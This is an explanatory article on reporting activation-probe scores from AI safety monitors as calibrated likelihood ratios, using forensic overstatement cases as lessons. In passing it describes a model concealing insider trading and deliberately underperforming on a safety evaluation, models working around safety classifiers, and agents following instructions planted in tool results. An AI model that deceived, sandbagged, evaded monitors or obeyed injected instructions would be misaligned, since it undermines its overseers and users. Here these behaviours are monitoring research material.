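# Reporting Activation-Probe Scores as Calibrated Evidence

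## Probe scores, likelihood ratios and base rates

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and returns a number. Developers train such probes to detect hazards, such as a user seeking instructions for a weapon or a model misleading the person it works for. A high number is evidence that the hazard is present, but the number alone does not show how strong that evidence is. The people and programs that act on the number need this information.

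Forensic scientists have worked on the same problem for decades. When they compare two fingerprints or voice recordings, they get a measure of similarity, and a court has to decide how much that measure should change its view of who left the print or made the call. The statistical answer is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one account of events is true, divided by its probability if the rival account is true. The same ratio can express the strength of a probe's output as evidence.

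### How a linear probe produces a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe holds one weight for each number in that list. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, which gives one value per token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest version as an average of those values over the n tokens of the text. With a constant b added, the score is

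score = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where w is the list of weights and x₁ to xₙ are the activations at each token. The weights come from training: an optimiser adjusts them until labelled harmful examples tend to score high and labelled harmless ones low. Many probes then pass the result through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Averaging token scores works badly on long inputs, because one dangerous paragraph in a hundred harmless pages barely moves the mean. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, dealt with this by tracking a moving average along the text and keeping its highest value. Other designs keep the highest single-token score, but He, Sel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that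 a few sensitive terms in a harmless discussion among biologists can then trigger the probe. Because probes combine token scores in different ways, a score of 3 from one probe has no fixed relation to a score of 3 from another.

A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model already computes to write its reply. A separate language model acting as monitor has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, to screen the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25% to the larger model's running cost, and assumed an illustrative 0.1% for a probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of about a millionfold over language-model monitors of similar accuracy. A developer can therefore run a probe on every conversation.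 Most of those conversations are harmless, which greatly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct.

### Who receives the output

Probe scores often go to an automated policy, which can log a conversation, escalate it to a slower check, or block it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", that monitor the model as it generates text. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Google has also deployed probes in Gemini.

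A person, such as a misuse analyst or an incident investigator, may also receive the output. OpenAI's system card provides for manual review of some accounts that cross a risk threshold. A blocking rule can work with only a cut-off, but a reviewer must decide how much weight to give the probe alongside the transcript and perhaps the account's history. Mistakes have consequences in both cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the safeguards for the later GPT-6 Astra model, warned users that the system might slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

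### Error rates and ranking

A hypothetical probe for misuse can illustrate the usual measures. Its scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 on harmless conversations, mean 3 on misuse conversations, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, though real scores are less regular. The operator raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds 2.33.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that raise an alarm. Here it is 1%, the part of the harmless bell curve above 2.33. The true positive rate (TPR), often called recall, is the share of misuse conversations that raise an alarm. Here it is 75%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so neither figure means much without the other.

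Researchers often summarise a probe's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and the invented probe has an AUROC of 0.983.

The AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays the same if every score is multiplied by ten or passed through a sigmoid. It also gives equal weight to every FPR, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator of a blocking system would accept. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues, in their study of re-used representations, replaced it with a version on a logarithmic scale that covers only FPRs between 0.1% and 10%.

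*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) is an example of how researchers usually report their results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on simple material, such as pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give a 1% FPR on chat data unrelated to deception, it detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

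Those figures are impressive, but they depend a good deal on measuring false alarms on ordinary chat "unrelated to deception". The probe fired much less on that chat than on honest answers given in settings where deception was a topic. The researchers took this as a sign that it might partly detect text about deception. An investigator who wants to know whether a model lied about its trades needs the false alarm rate on honest answers about trades, which a rate measured on ordinary chat does not supply. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also reports that probes of this simple kind respond to spurious correlations and raise false alarms on responses that are not deceptive.

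A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good performance at a low FPR. The existing kind of probe that He and colleagues set out to improve already had an AUROC of 0.974, close to the invented probe's 0.983. They raised the TPR at a 1% FPR by 35.55% by training a probe to detect consistent evidence across several stretches of text, so the older design had been missing many harmful conversations at that rate. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% FPR. The best language-model monitor in the same comparison caught 55%.

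### From an alarm to the odds of misuse

An FPR of 1% means that the probability of an alarm given a harmless conversation is 1%. The probability that a conversation is harmless given an alarm can differ greatly from this, depending on how common misuse is. Concluding from a 1% FPR that an alarm is 99% likely to be right confuses the two probabilities, a mistake known in the courts as the prosecutor's fallacy.

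Take two competing statements about a conversation. H1 is that it is misuse, and H2 is that it is not. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if H1 is true than if H2 is true. When the evidence is simply that the probe raised an alarm, the two probabilities are the TPR and the FPR:

LR of an alarm = TPR / FPR = 0.75 / 0.01 = 75

The other quantity needed is the prior odds, the odds of H1 against H2 before considering the evidence. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For a conversation picked at random from the monitored traffic, the prior odds follow from the base rate, the share of that traffic in which H1 is true. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999.

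Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from two probabilities. The probability that a conversation is misuse and raises an alarm is P(H1) × P(alarm | H1), where the bar means "given". The probability that it is harmless and raises an alarm is P(H2) × P(alarm | H2). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of misuse among conversations that raise an alarm. These odds equal the prior odds, P(H1) / P(H2), times the LR, P(alarm | H1) / P(alarm | H2).

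In the example the posterior odds are 75 to 9,999, or about 1 to 133. Counting gives the same answer. A million conversations contain 100 cases of misuse, of which 75 raise an alarm, and 999,900 harmless conversations, of which 1%, or 9,999, raise an alarm. Of the 10,074 alarms, 0.74% are for actual misuse.

The probe is still useful, since an alarm raises the probability of misuse about 74-fold, from a very low base of 0.01% to 0.74%. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence against misuse, with an LR of 0.25/0.99, or about a quarter, and the probe misses 25 of the 100 cases of misuse.

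With the probe and the threshold unchanged, the base rate alone moves the share of true alarms from nearly all to almost none:

| Base rate of misuse | True alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 375,000 | 5,000 | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,500 | 9,900 | 43.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 750 | 9,990 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75 | 9,999 | 0.74% |

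Benchmarks tend to fall in the top row. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the examples were high-stakes. Deployed systems probably fall near the bottom row or below it. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, which is close to 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports certain misaligned actions, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Both figures depend on what monitoring or automated grading detected, and OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so they indicate only an order of magnitude. They also concern different hazards. For attempts to obtain weapons information, the Anthropic researchers who studied re-used representations simply assumed that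 harmful inputs make up a negligible share of traffic.

A stricter system raises fewer false alarms, but most of its flags can still be wrong when misuse is rare. In a trial run, the complete Anthropic system, with the probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were misuse, that million would contain 100 cases, so even if the system caught all of them, 400 of its 500 flags would be false.

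### Score, probability, likelihood ratio and decision

Suppose one conversation in the example scores 2.8. That number is a position on this probe's own scale, and readers can't interpret it without knowing how other conversations score.

The conversation crossed the threshold, which has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 75. Its exact score of 2.8 has its own LR, which may differ. The LR depends on how the probe behaves on misuse and on harmless conversations, but not on how common misuse is, so a probe's developer can in principle report it without knowing every customer's traffic.

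The probability that the conversation is misuse, given the alarm, is 0.74%. Calculating this probability requires both the likelihood ratio and the prior odds. It would be far higher for an account already under investigation, even with the same probe output.

People most easily confuse score and probability when a probe ends in a sigmoid, because an output of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance. It usually is not, partly because the output depends on the proportion of positive examples in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes for bioweapons requests on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. On data with that mix, an output of 0.9 could at best mean odds of 9 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 9,999, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09%. A probe may also not be calibrated even on data with the training mix. To select the cases on which their probe was least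 certain, McKenzie and colleagues chose scores near the median of the data, because an output of 0.5 did not reliably mark an even chance.

What to do about the conversation also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. At 133 false alarms for every true one, a quick second check may be well worth running if the hazard is a biological weapon, but banning every flagged account would be indefensible. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The threshold therefore reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is as well as a fact about the scores, and a reader who sees only "flagged" cannot separate the two.

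### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two meanings in the literature on probes. One is adjusting how readily a system acts. Cunningham and colleagues use it this way in the paper on Anthropic's newer system, where they write that they "calibrated classifier thresholds" to produce a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI does too when it says in *Path to Astra* that it will "keep calibrating these safeguards" to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The other meaning is how far a probe's outputs can be trusted as probabilities, which is what McKenzie and colleagues have in mind when they mention "imperfect probe calibration". Forensic scientists use the word in a closely related way for likelihood ratios. Reported ratios are calibrated if, for example, a reported LR of 100 occurs 100 times as often when H1 is true as when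 H2 is true.

A system can be calibrated in one sense and badly calibrated in the other. Suppose an engineer multiplies all the scores in the example by ten. Moving the threshold from 2.33 to 23.3 restores exactly the same alarms, with the same 1% FPR, and the engineer might well call the system recalibrated. But a table that converted the old scores into likelihood ratios would now give badly wrong values. From here on, "calibration" refers only to whether reported numbers, above all likelihood ratios, are accurate. Choosing the score that triggers an alarm is called "threshold setting", even where the original paper calls it calibration.

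## How forensic experts overstated their evidence

Checking whether a reported strength of evidence is accurate requires cases where someone knows the truth. Forensic examiners in the United States testified for decades without making that check. The FBI later reviewed its own hair examiners' testimony and recorded the unchecked claims they had made to juries. A report on a probe score could easily make many of the same claims.

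### What a hair comparison can show

In a microscopic hair comparison, an examiner compares a hair from a crime scene with hairs from a known person on more than 20 features, such as the pigment and the structure of the core. Hairs from one head vary, so the examiner collects about 50 from the known person. If the crime-scene hair falls within their range, the examiner may call it "consistent". Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues point out in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (2023) that a range is much easier to match than a single hair.

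A clear difference between the hairs lets the examiner rule the person out, but agreement means only that the person could be the source, as could everyone else whose hair would also agree. Nobody has measured how many people that is. In a background paper for its proposed rules on testimony, the Department of Justice defended the method as valid but accepted that it cannot identify an individual or support a statistical weight. An examiner could say that agreement was likely if the suspect was the source, but did not know how likely it was if someone else was, and so could not calculate a likelihood ratio. A developer who knows a probe's TPR but has never measured its FPR cannot calculate one either.

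In the 1970s, Barry Gaudette, a prominent hair researcher, tried to measure how often hairs from different people look the same. In 370,230 comparisons of head hairs, he found only nine pairs from different people that he could not tell apart, or about 1 in 41,000. Other researchers criticised his methods, and one of his own later tests suggests the figure was unreliable. He asked three trainees to match a single hair to samples from 100 people. All three picked the right person, but one also picked someone else. One false association in 297 comparisons with the wrong person is far more than 1 in 41,000, though trainees may do worse than experts and one error is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

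### The FBI's review of its hair examiners

In 1982 a court convicted Donald Gates after an FBI examiner testified that his hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. DNA evidence cleared him in 2009, and by 2012 DNA tests had contradicted FBI hair examiners in two more cases. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). According to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the agreement let all sides review the testimony independently and set out a procedure for resolving disagreements.

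The partners first wrote down what the science allowed an examiner to claim. FBI scientists and lawyers tried this standard on 12 transcripts and turned the results into guidance for the full review. The review covered convictions in cases where an examiner had linked a hair to someone before 2000 and nobody had tested the hair's DNA. One erroneous statement was enough to classify a transcript as erroneous, even if the examiner had said elsewhere that hair comparison could not identify a person.

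The reviewers looked for three types of error. One was stating or implying that a hair came from a particular person and nobody else. At Santae Tribble's murder trial in 1980, for example, an FBI examiner said that a hair in a stocking found near the scene came from Tribble. DNA testing later showed that the hair was not Tribble's.

Examiners also attached a probability to the match, in numbers or words, without data to support it. One told a jury there was only a "very remote possibility" that the hair came from anyone but the defendant.

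The last overstatement was to present experience as if it were a measurement. Cole and colleagues illustrate it with a 1990 trial outside the review, in which the FBI examiner Michael Malone said that in 10,000 comparisons he had only twice found hairs from two different people that he could not tell apart. Malone was describing casework, where he did not know whose hairs they really were, so his comparisons could show how often he had declared a match but not how often he had been wrong.

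The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) gives the first results, which the partners announced in April 2015. The FBI had by then reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. Examiners had given incriminating testimony at trial in 268 of the reviewed cases, and the reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 of those, or 96%. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of the defendants sentenced to death had already been executed.

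The 96% measures how often examiners overstated their evidence. The share of hair comparisons that were wrong could be anything from 0 to 100%. Most of the defendants remain convicted. The FBI has not released the transcripts, the case names or a full account of its methods, so outside researchers cannot check how it classified the testimony.

By 2018 the review also covered written laboratory reports. Reviewers found erroneous statements in 856 of 1,729 reports (50%), compared with 450 of 484 transcripts (93%). In one case an examiner wrote that a hair "could have originated" from the victim, then told the jury that it had "a unique pattern". Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the gap is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. They also note that testimony is longer than a report, and that many of the written reports probably came from cases that ended in guilty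 pleas. A probe result may likewise pass from a log entry to a written summary to a spoken briefing, and someone can make it sound stronger at each step.

The FBI hired the consulting firm ABS Group to study the causes. In 2018 the firm mostly blamed weak leadership and overconfidence among the laboratory's managers. It also found that examiners had no explicit criteria for deciding when testimony went beyond the science. Two former heads of the hair unit said they had lacked the training to say how often hairs from different people might appear to match, which was a crucial question for jurors.

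Testimony that avoided all three types of error could still help convict an innocent person when jurors had to guess how strong the evidence was. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's categories to 99 exonerations in which state or local examiners had linked a hair to the crime. The evidence met the FBI's standard for "appropriate" testimony in 61% of them, often because the examiner had said only that hairs were "similar" or "consistent". The sample included only wrongful convictions, so it cannot show how often such wording misleads a jury.

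### The prosecutor's fallacy in court

Some examiners combined an invented number with the prosecutor's fallacy. In the California case that led to Glenn Payne's 1990 rape conviction, for example, hair expert Mark Moriyama testified that there was a 1 in 2,700 chance that a hair found on Payne or his clothing came from someone other than the victim.

If 1 in 2,700 had been a sound estimate of how often a random person's hair would match the victim's, it would have been the probability of a match, given that the hair came from someone else. Moriyama presented it as the probability that the hair came from someone else, given a match.

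The difference is enormous if many people could have shed the hair. Take a pool of 270,000 people, with nothing else to distinguish them. The prior odds that the victim was the source are 1 to 269,999. If her own hair was certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 2,700, and

posterior odds = (1 / 269,999) × 2,700 ≈ 1 / 100

About 100 other people in the pool would also match, so the chance that the hair came from someone other than the victim is about 99%, even though the match multiplies the odds that it was the victim's by 2,700. Other evidence might narrow the pool to a few people, but a hair examiner has no basis for assuming that it does.

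Moriyama then gave a 1 in 48 chance that a second hair came from someone other than Payne, and multiplied the two figures to get 1 in 129,600. Almost 20 years later, after Payne had spent 15 years in prison, Moriyama said he no longer considered the statistics scientifically valid.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners claimed that they could identify a single person, which hair examiners had long acknowledged, at least officially, that they could not do. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. The FBI searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. One search produced 20 candidates, and Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list.

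FBI examiner Terry Green concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Two colleagues agreed, as did an expert the court later appointed. The FBI's affidavit called the result a "100% identification". The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and he spent 14 days in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI then withdrew its identification and apologised.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that Mayfield's print resembled Daoud's, with as many as ten features in similar positions. The size of the search made such a coincidence more likely, because a search through millions of prints finds the closest wrong ones as well as the right one, if the right one is there. One fingerprint expert told the inspectors that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications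 in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search. Similarly, when a probe screens a million conversations, its alarms include the highest-scoring harmless ones, so a reviewer should expect some of these to look strikingly like misuse.

Green then made the resemblance look closer than it was. He had marked seven features of the crime-scene print before seeing Mayfield's. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, and Daoud's print later showed that four of the five original readings had been correct. He also marked five features that did not exist on Daoud's finger. The inspectors called this circular reasoning. A reviewer who knows that a conversation scored 2.8 before reading it could likewise take an ambiguous question as a sign of bad intent.

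The experts who examined the case disagreed about the role of verification. Both of Green's colleagues knew his conclusion when they looked at the print. Members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that this had biased their judgement, and also blamed the pressure of a high-profile case. The inspectors found too little evidence for either explanation, partly because the court's expert was independent of the FBI and still made the same error. But that expert's account suggests that he, too, knew what the FBI had concluded. One of Green's colleagues admitted that knowing the earlier conclusions had biased him. He had headed a fingerprint unit since 2001 and, in thousands of identifications, had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier.

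The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they first identified him. They had learned this, and that he had represented a convicted terrorist, by the time the Spanish police reported in April that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, the laboratory's staff said they were "absolutely confident" in their result. The inspectors concluded that what the examiners had learned about Mayfield probably contributed to their failure to reconsider, but gave more weight to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own infallibility.

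The inspectors recommended several changes, including blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. By 2011, when the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, the FBI required examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at anyone's known prints.

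### The demand for measured error rates

In 2009, a National Academy of Sciences committee published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review of forensic science as a whole. The committee found no accepted statistics on how common particular hair features are, and no uniform standard for how many features must agree before an examiner declares a match. It asked for research into the accuracy and reliability of forensic methods, and into human error and bias.

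*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's science advisers (PCAST), made the demand more specific for methods that compare features, such as fingerprint, hair and firearms analysis. It called for studies in which examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know, so that false matches can be counted. Without an error rate from such studies, a jury cannot know how much weight to give a declared match.

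Many practitioners objected. Some complained that only one of the council's 19 members had practised forensic science. Defenders of firearms analysis said the council had discounted eight of the nine validation studies it examined because of their design, and had miscounted the results of some. In *Perspectives on Error Reporting in Forensic Casework and Testimony*, Shappell argued that the debate was pointless until someone could define and measure the numerator and denominator of an error rate. He also thought it more important to learn when and why errors occur.

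Shappell was right that an error rate means little without a clear denominator. For a probe, the share of harmless conversations that raise an alarm differs from the share of harmless accounts that do. This is a reason to define the denominator when reporting an error rate. Explaining why errors happen can be useful, but a reader can't use the explanation to judge how much weight a particular result deserves.

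Error rates should also include coincidental matches, in which an examiner links a hair to the wrong person because two people's hairs have the same features. The Department of Justice argued that such a match is not necessarily a mistake. That may be fair to the examiner, but the match still misleads a juror who wants to know whose hair it was. Similarly, an alarm on a harmless conversation is a false positive even if the probe did exactly what its training led it to do.

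### The same failures in a probe report

Five distinct failures emerge from these cases, and each could appear in a report on the invented conversation that scored 2.8.

| Failure | Sentence that would repeat it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a unique source | "This activation pattern occurs only when a user intends misuse." | About 1 harmless conversation in 400 scores 2.8 or higher. |
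| Inventing a statistic | "The probe is 94% confident that this is misuse." | The figure is the sigmoid of 2.8, and nobody has tested it against real outcomes. |
| Citing experience in place of validation | "In two years, our analysts have hardly ever seen a false alarm at this score." | The analysts know what they concluded about past alarms, which may not be what was true. |
| Transposing the conditional | "The false positive rate is 1%, so this alarm is 99% likely to be correct." | If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, the probability is 0.74%. |
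| Hiding error rates | "The probe found activity consistent with misuse." | Readers cannot tell how often harmless conversations produce the same result. |

The last sentence is probably the easiest to let through, because it sounds cautious and contains no false statement. It also closely resembles the hair testimony that the FBI classified as appropriate.

### Where probes differ from forensic examiners

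Probes are much easier to test than hair examiners. A developer can run one on thousands of labelled conversations, count the errors, and repeat the test after every change. Wanting to please a prosecutor can bias an examiner but not a probe, though the people who describe the probe's output may have reasons to make it sound impressive. Hair examiners could say that nobody had collected the data they needed, but a developer who leaves out the false positive rate rarely has that excuse.

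Forensic scientists can often establish the truth more firmly than people who label data for probes. A hair came from one person, and a DNA test can often show that it did not come from the defendant. Some probe labels are nearly as reliable, such as whether a reply contains working instructions for a weapon, but labels that depend on a model's intent are much less reliable. If a model gives a false account of a trade, it may be deceiving the user, making a mistake or playing a part that its instructions assigned to it. Careful labellers can disagree about which, and no later test is certain to resolve the disagreement. The measured false positive rate then depends partly on whose definition of deception the labellers used. If they could also see the probe's scores while labelling, they may have adjusted their judgements to fit, as Green did with Mayfield's print, which would make the error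 rate look lower than it is.

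## Deciding what the score is evidence for

Before computing anything, a developer should write down H1, H2, the reference population and the alarm unit. The reference population is the set of harmless cases used to estimate how often a score would occur if H2 were true. The alarm unit is the thing reviewed once for each alarm, such as a conversation, a task or an account. A developer who chooses these after seeing the results can pick whichever combination makes the probe look best, much as Green revised the features of the Madrid print after seeing Mayfield's.

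### One score, two alternatives

Suppose the invented probe detects cyber misuse, meaning requests for help attacking computer systems without the owner's permission. Some harmless traffic comes from security professionals who ask about the same techniques. Say this legitimate security work makes up 10,000 of every million conversations, and its scores average 1 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation of 1. The false positive rate (FPR) is still 1% across all harmless traffic, but it is 9.2% on security work.

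About 1 in 400 harmless conversations scores 2.8 or higher, but among those about security the rate is 1 in 28. An alarm has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 75 against harmless traffic in general, but only about 8 (0.75/0.092) against security work. Both ratios are correct, but neither is much use to a reader unless the report states which alternative hypothesis (H2) it uses.

The prior odds change too. With 100 cases of misuse per million conversations, the odds of misuse against security work are 1 to 100, compared with 1 to 9,999 for traffic as a whole. An LR of 8 then gives a probability of about 8%, from 75 true alarms and 918 false ones. Mixing the two comparisons counts the subject matter twice. A reviewer who raises the prior odds to 1 to 100 because a conversation is about security, and then applies the LR of 75, will get 43% instead of about 8%.

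Real probes show gaps of this size. Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe at a single threshold on several kinds of harmless input. One set contained security requests that superficially resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable tests on a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI.

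| Probe | Harmless cases | Share that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Short security requests | 6.71% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Security conversations over several turns | 11.48% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Short security requests | 5.73% |

The Gemini probe caught 91.4% of short attack prompts, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 131 against ordinary coding prompts and about 14 against short security requests. Kramár and colleagues accepted this difference by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security request. That weighting may be sensible for a blocking rule, but a reviewer who receives the alarms needs to know about it, because many false alarms will come from security professionals.

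*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of detectors for security logs, uses synthetic data that include nightly backups, emergency repairs and other innocent work that resembles an attack. Each kind of work has its own label, so the researchers can trace every false alarm to a cause. A probe developer could likewise give separate labels to innocent requests from penetration testers, students and malware analysts.

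### The eight-field contract

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a longer list of things to settle in advance, called an "Operational Validity Contract", and applies it to four datasets. In the first, the probe has to recognise the high-stakes inputs that McKenzie and colleagues used. In the second, LASR, the probe predicts, before a small Llama model has written anything, whether it will refuse a request.

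The remaining datasets involve agents, which are models that act through software tools. In AgentDojo, the result of a tool call contains instructions planted by an attacker, and the probe predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software through a browser, and the probe predicts whether the agent will fail at its task.

The contract has eight fields:

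| Field | What to write down | Gao's entry for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or behaviour to detect | The agent carries out the planted instructions |
| Observability | The information available without activations when the probe gives its score | The visible history up to and including the planted text |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task, with the model and its settings fixed |
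| Timing | When the probe reads the activations | At the agent's first request after the tool result |
| Unit | The thing on which an alarm uses up review time | One security case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The rival method that sees only the visible information | Word statistics, details of the tools, and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | The independent cases and the rule that fix the threshold | The highest harmless score in each of a separate set of cases |
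| Cost | Computing, review and intervention costs | False alarms and detections only, with later costs unmeasured |

A result applies only to the entries that produced it, so anyone who changes an entry needs new data or an argument that the result carries over. The identity of the test requests is easy to overlook. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, which could have made the probe look better than it was. Gao therefore repeated the analysis on the 762 requests that were new to the probe. The AUROC was 0.942 on these and 0.934 on all 969, so the overlap had not inflated the original result.

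The contract has no separate field for H2. It covers harmless cases under calibration, because Gao was concerned with setting thresholds. A likelihood ratio depends on H2 as much as on H1, so a developer who reports one should list the reference population separately.

Gao also separates three levels of claim. "Representation accessibility" means that a fixed probe ranks new cases well. "Restricted predictive value" means that the probe also improves on a strong baseline that uses only the information visible at the same moment. "Alarm-policy validity" has further requirements, including a threshold fixed on independent data, an acceptable false alarm rate on the test data, enough hazardous cases to measure detection, and a statement of costs.

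None of the four datasets reached the highest level, although AUROCs went as high as 0.957. The high-stakes inputs and LASR reached the middle level, and the two agent datasets reached only the lowest. As Gao acknowledges, these results don't show that probes generally fail. The datasets are not a random sample, and some requirements, such as detecting at least 80% of hazardous cases, were chosen for the project. The levels still help match claims to evidence. A good AUROC on new data supports the claim "scores tend to be higher when the user intends misuse", but not "an alarm at this threshold justifies a review".

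### Counting steps, tasks and accounts

The unit matters because a long task gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it scores every step an agent takes, and 5% of harmless steps raise an alarm. The chance that a step raises none is 0.95. If the steps are independent, the chance that ten in a row raise none is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, so 40.1% of harmless ten-step tasks contain at least one false alarm. In general, for a rate p per step and n steps,

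FPR per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per step, the rate is 22.6% for five steps and 64.2% for twenty.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If the probe raises an alarm on 5% of steps and each task has ten steps, the rate per task can range from 5%, when the same few tasks set off the probe at every step, to 50%, when no task has more than one alarm. As Gao points out, the rate per task therefore cannot be calculated from the rate per step, however many steps a developer collects. Measuring it requires counting the tasks with at least one alarm.

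Alfano and colleagues divided each recorded session into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. In wholly harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks but 5.44% of the sessions. Their other figures imply that these sessions averaged about 13 chunks. If false alarms were independent, the probe would have flagged roughly 10% of sessions that long. False alarms therefore probably cluster in particular sessions, though differences in session length would also bring the share below 10%. The researchers set their threshold on whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt legitimate work.

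The unit also changes which cases count as hazardous. Gao's unit for AgentDojo was a security case that the agent attempted ten times, as a system that retries its tasks might do. With one attempt per case, 14 test cases contained an unsafe attempt. With ten attempts, the number rose to 38, and 31 of those cases also contained a safe attempt, so the same case could produce both a false alarm and a correct one. Rates from the ten-attempt test are weak evidence about a system that tries once.

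In the running example, the 1% FPR applies to single conversations. An account with 50 harmless conversations a month has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. A team that reviews accounts but quotes the 1% would badly underestimate how many innocent customers it will investigate.

### Checking what the probe responds to

A probe's score is evidence about whatever separated the two groups of training examples. That may not be H1, even if the developer defined H1 carefully.

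One developer trained a probe to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it, and got an AUROC of 1.00. A single tag in the prompt distinguished the monitored conversations from the others. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, chance level, while deleting a random span of the same length made almost no difference. The probe evidently depended on the tag. It is harder to say whether the probe merely recognised the text, because the tag was also how the model could tell it was being monitored, so deleting it may have removed the belief too. A more informative test would convey the monitoring in different words and check whether the score still rose.

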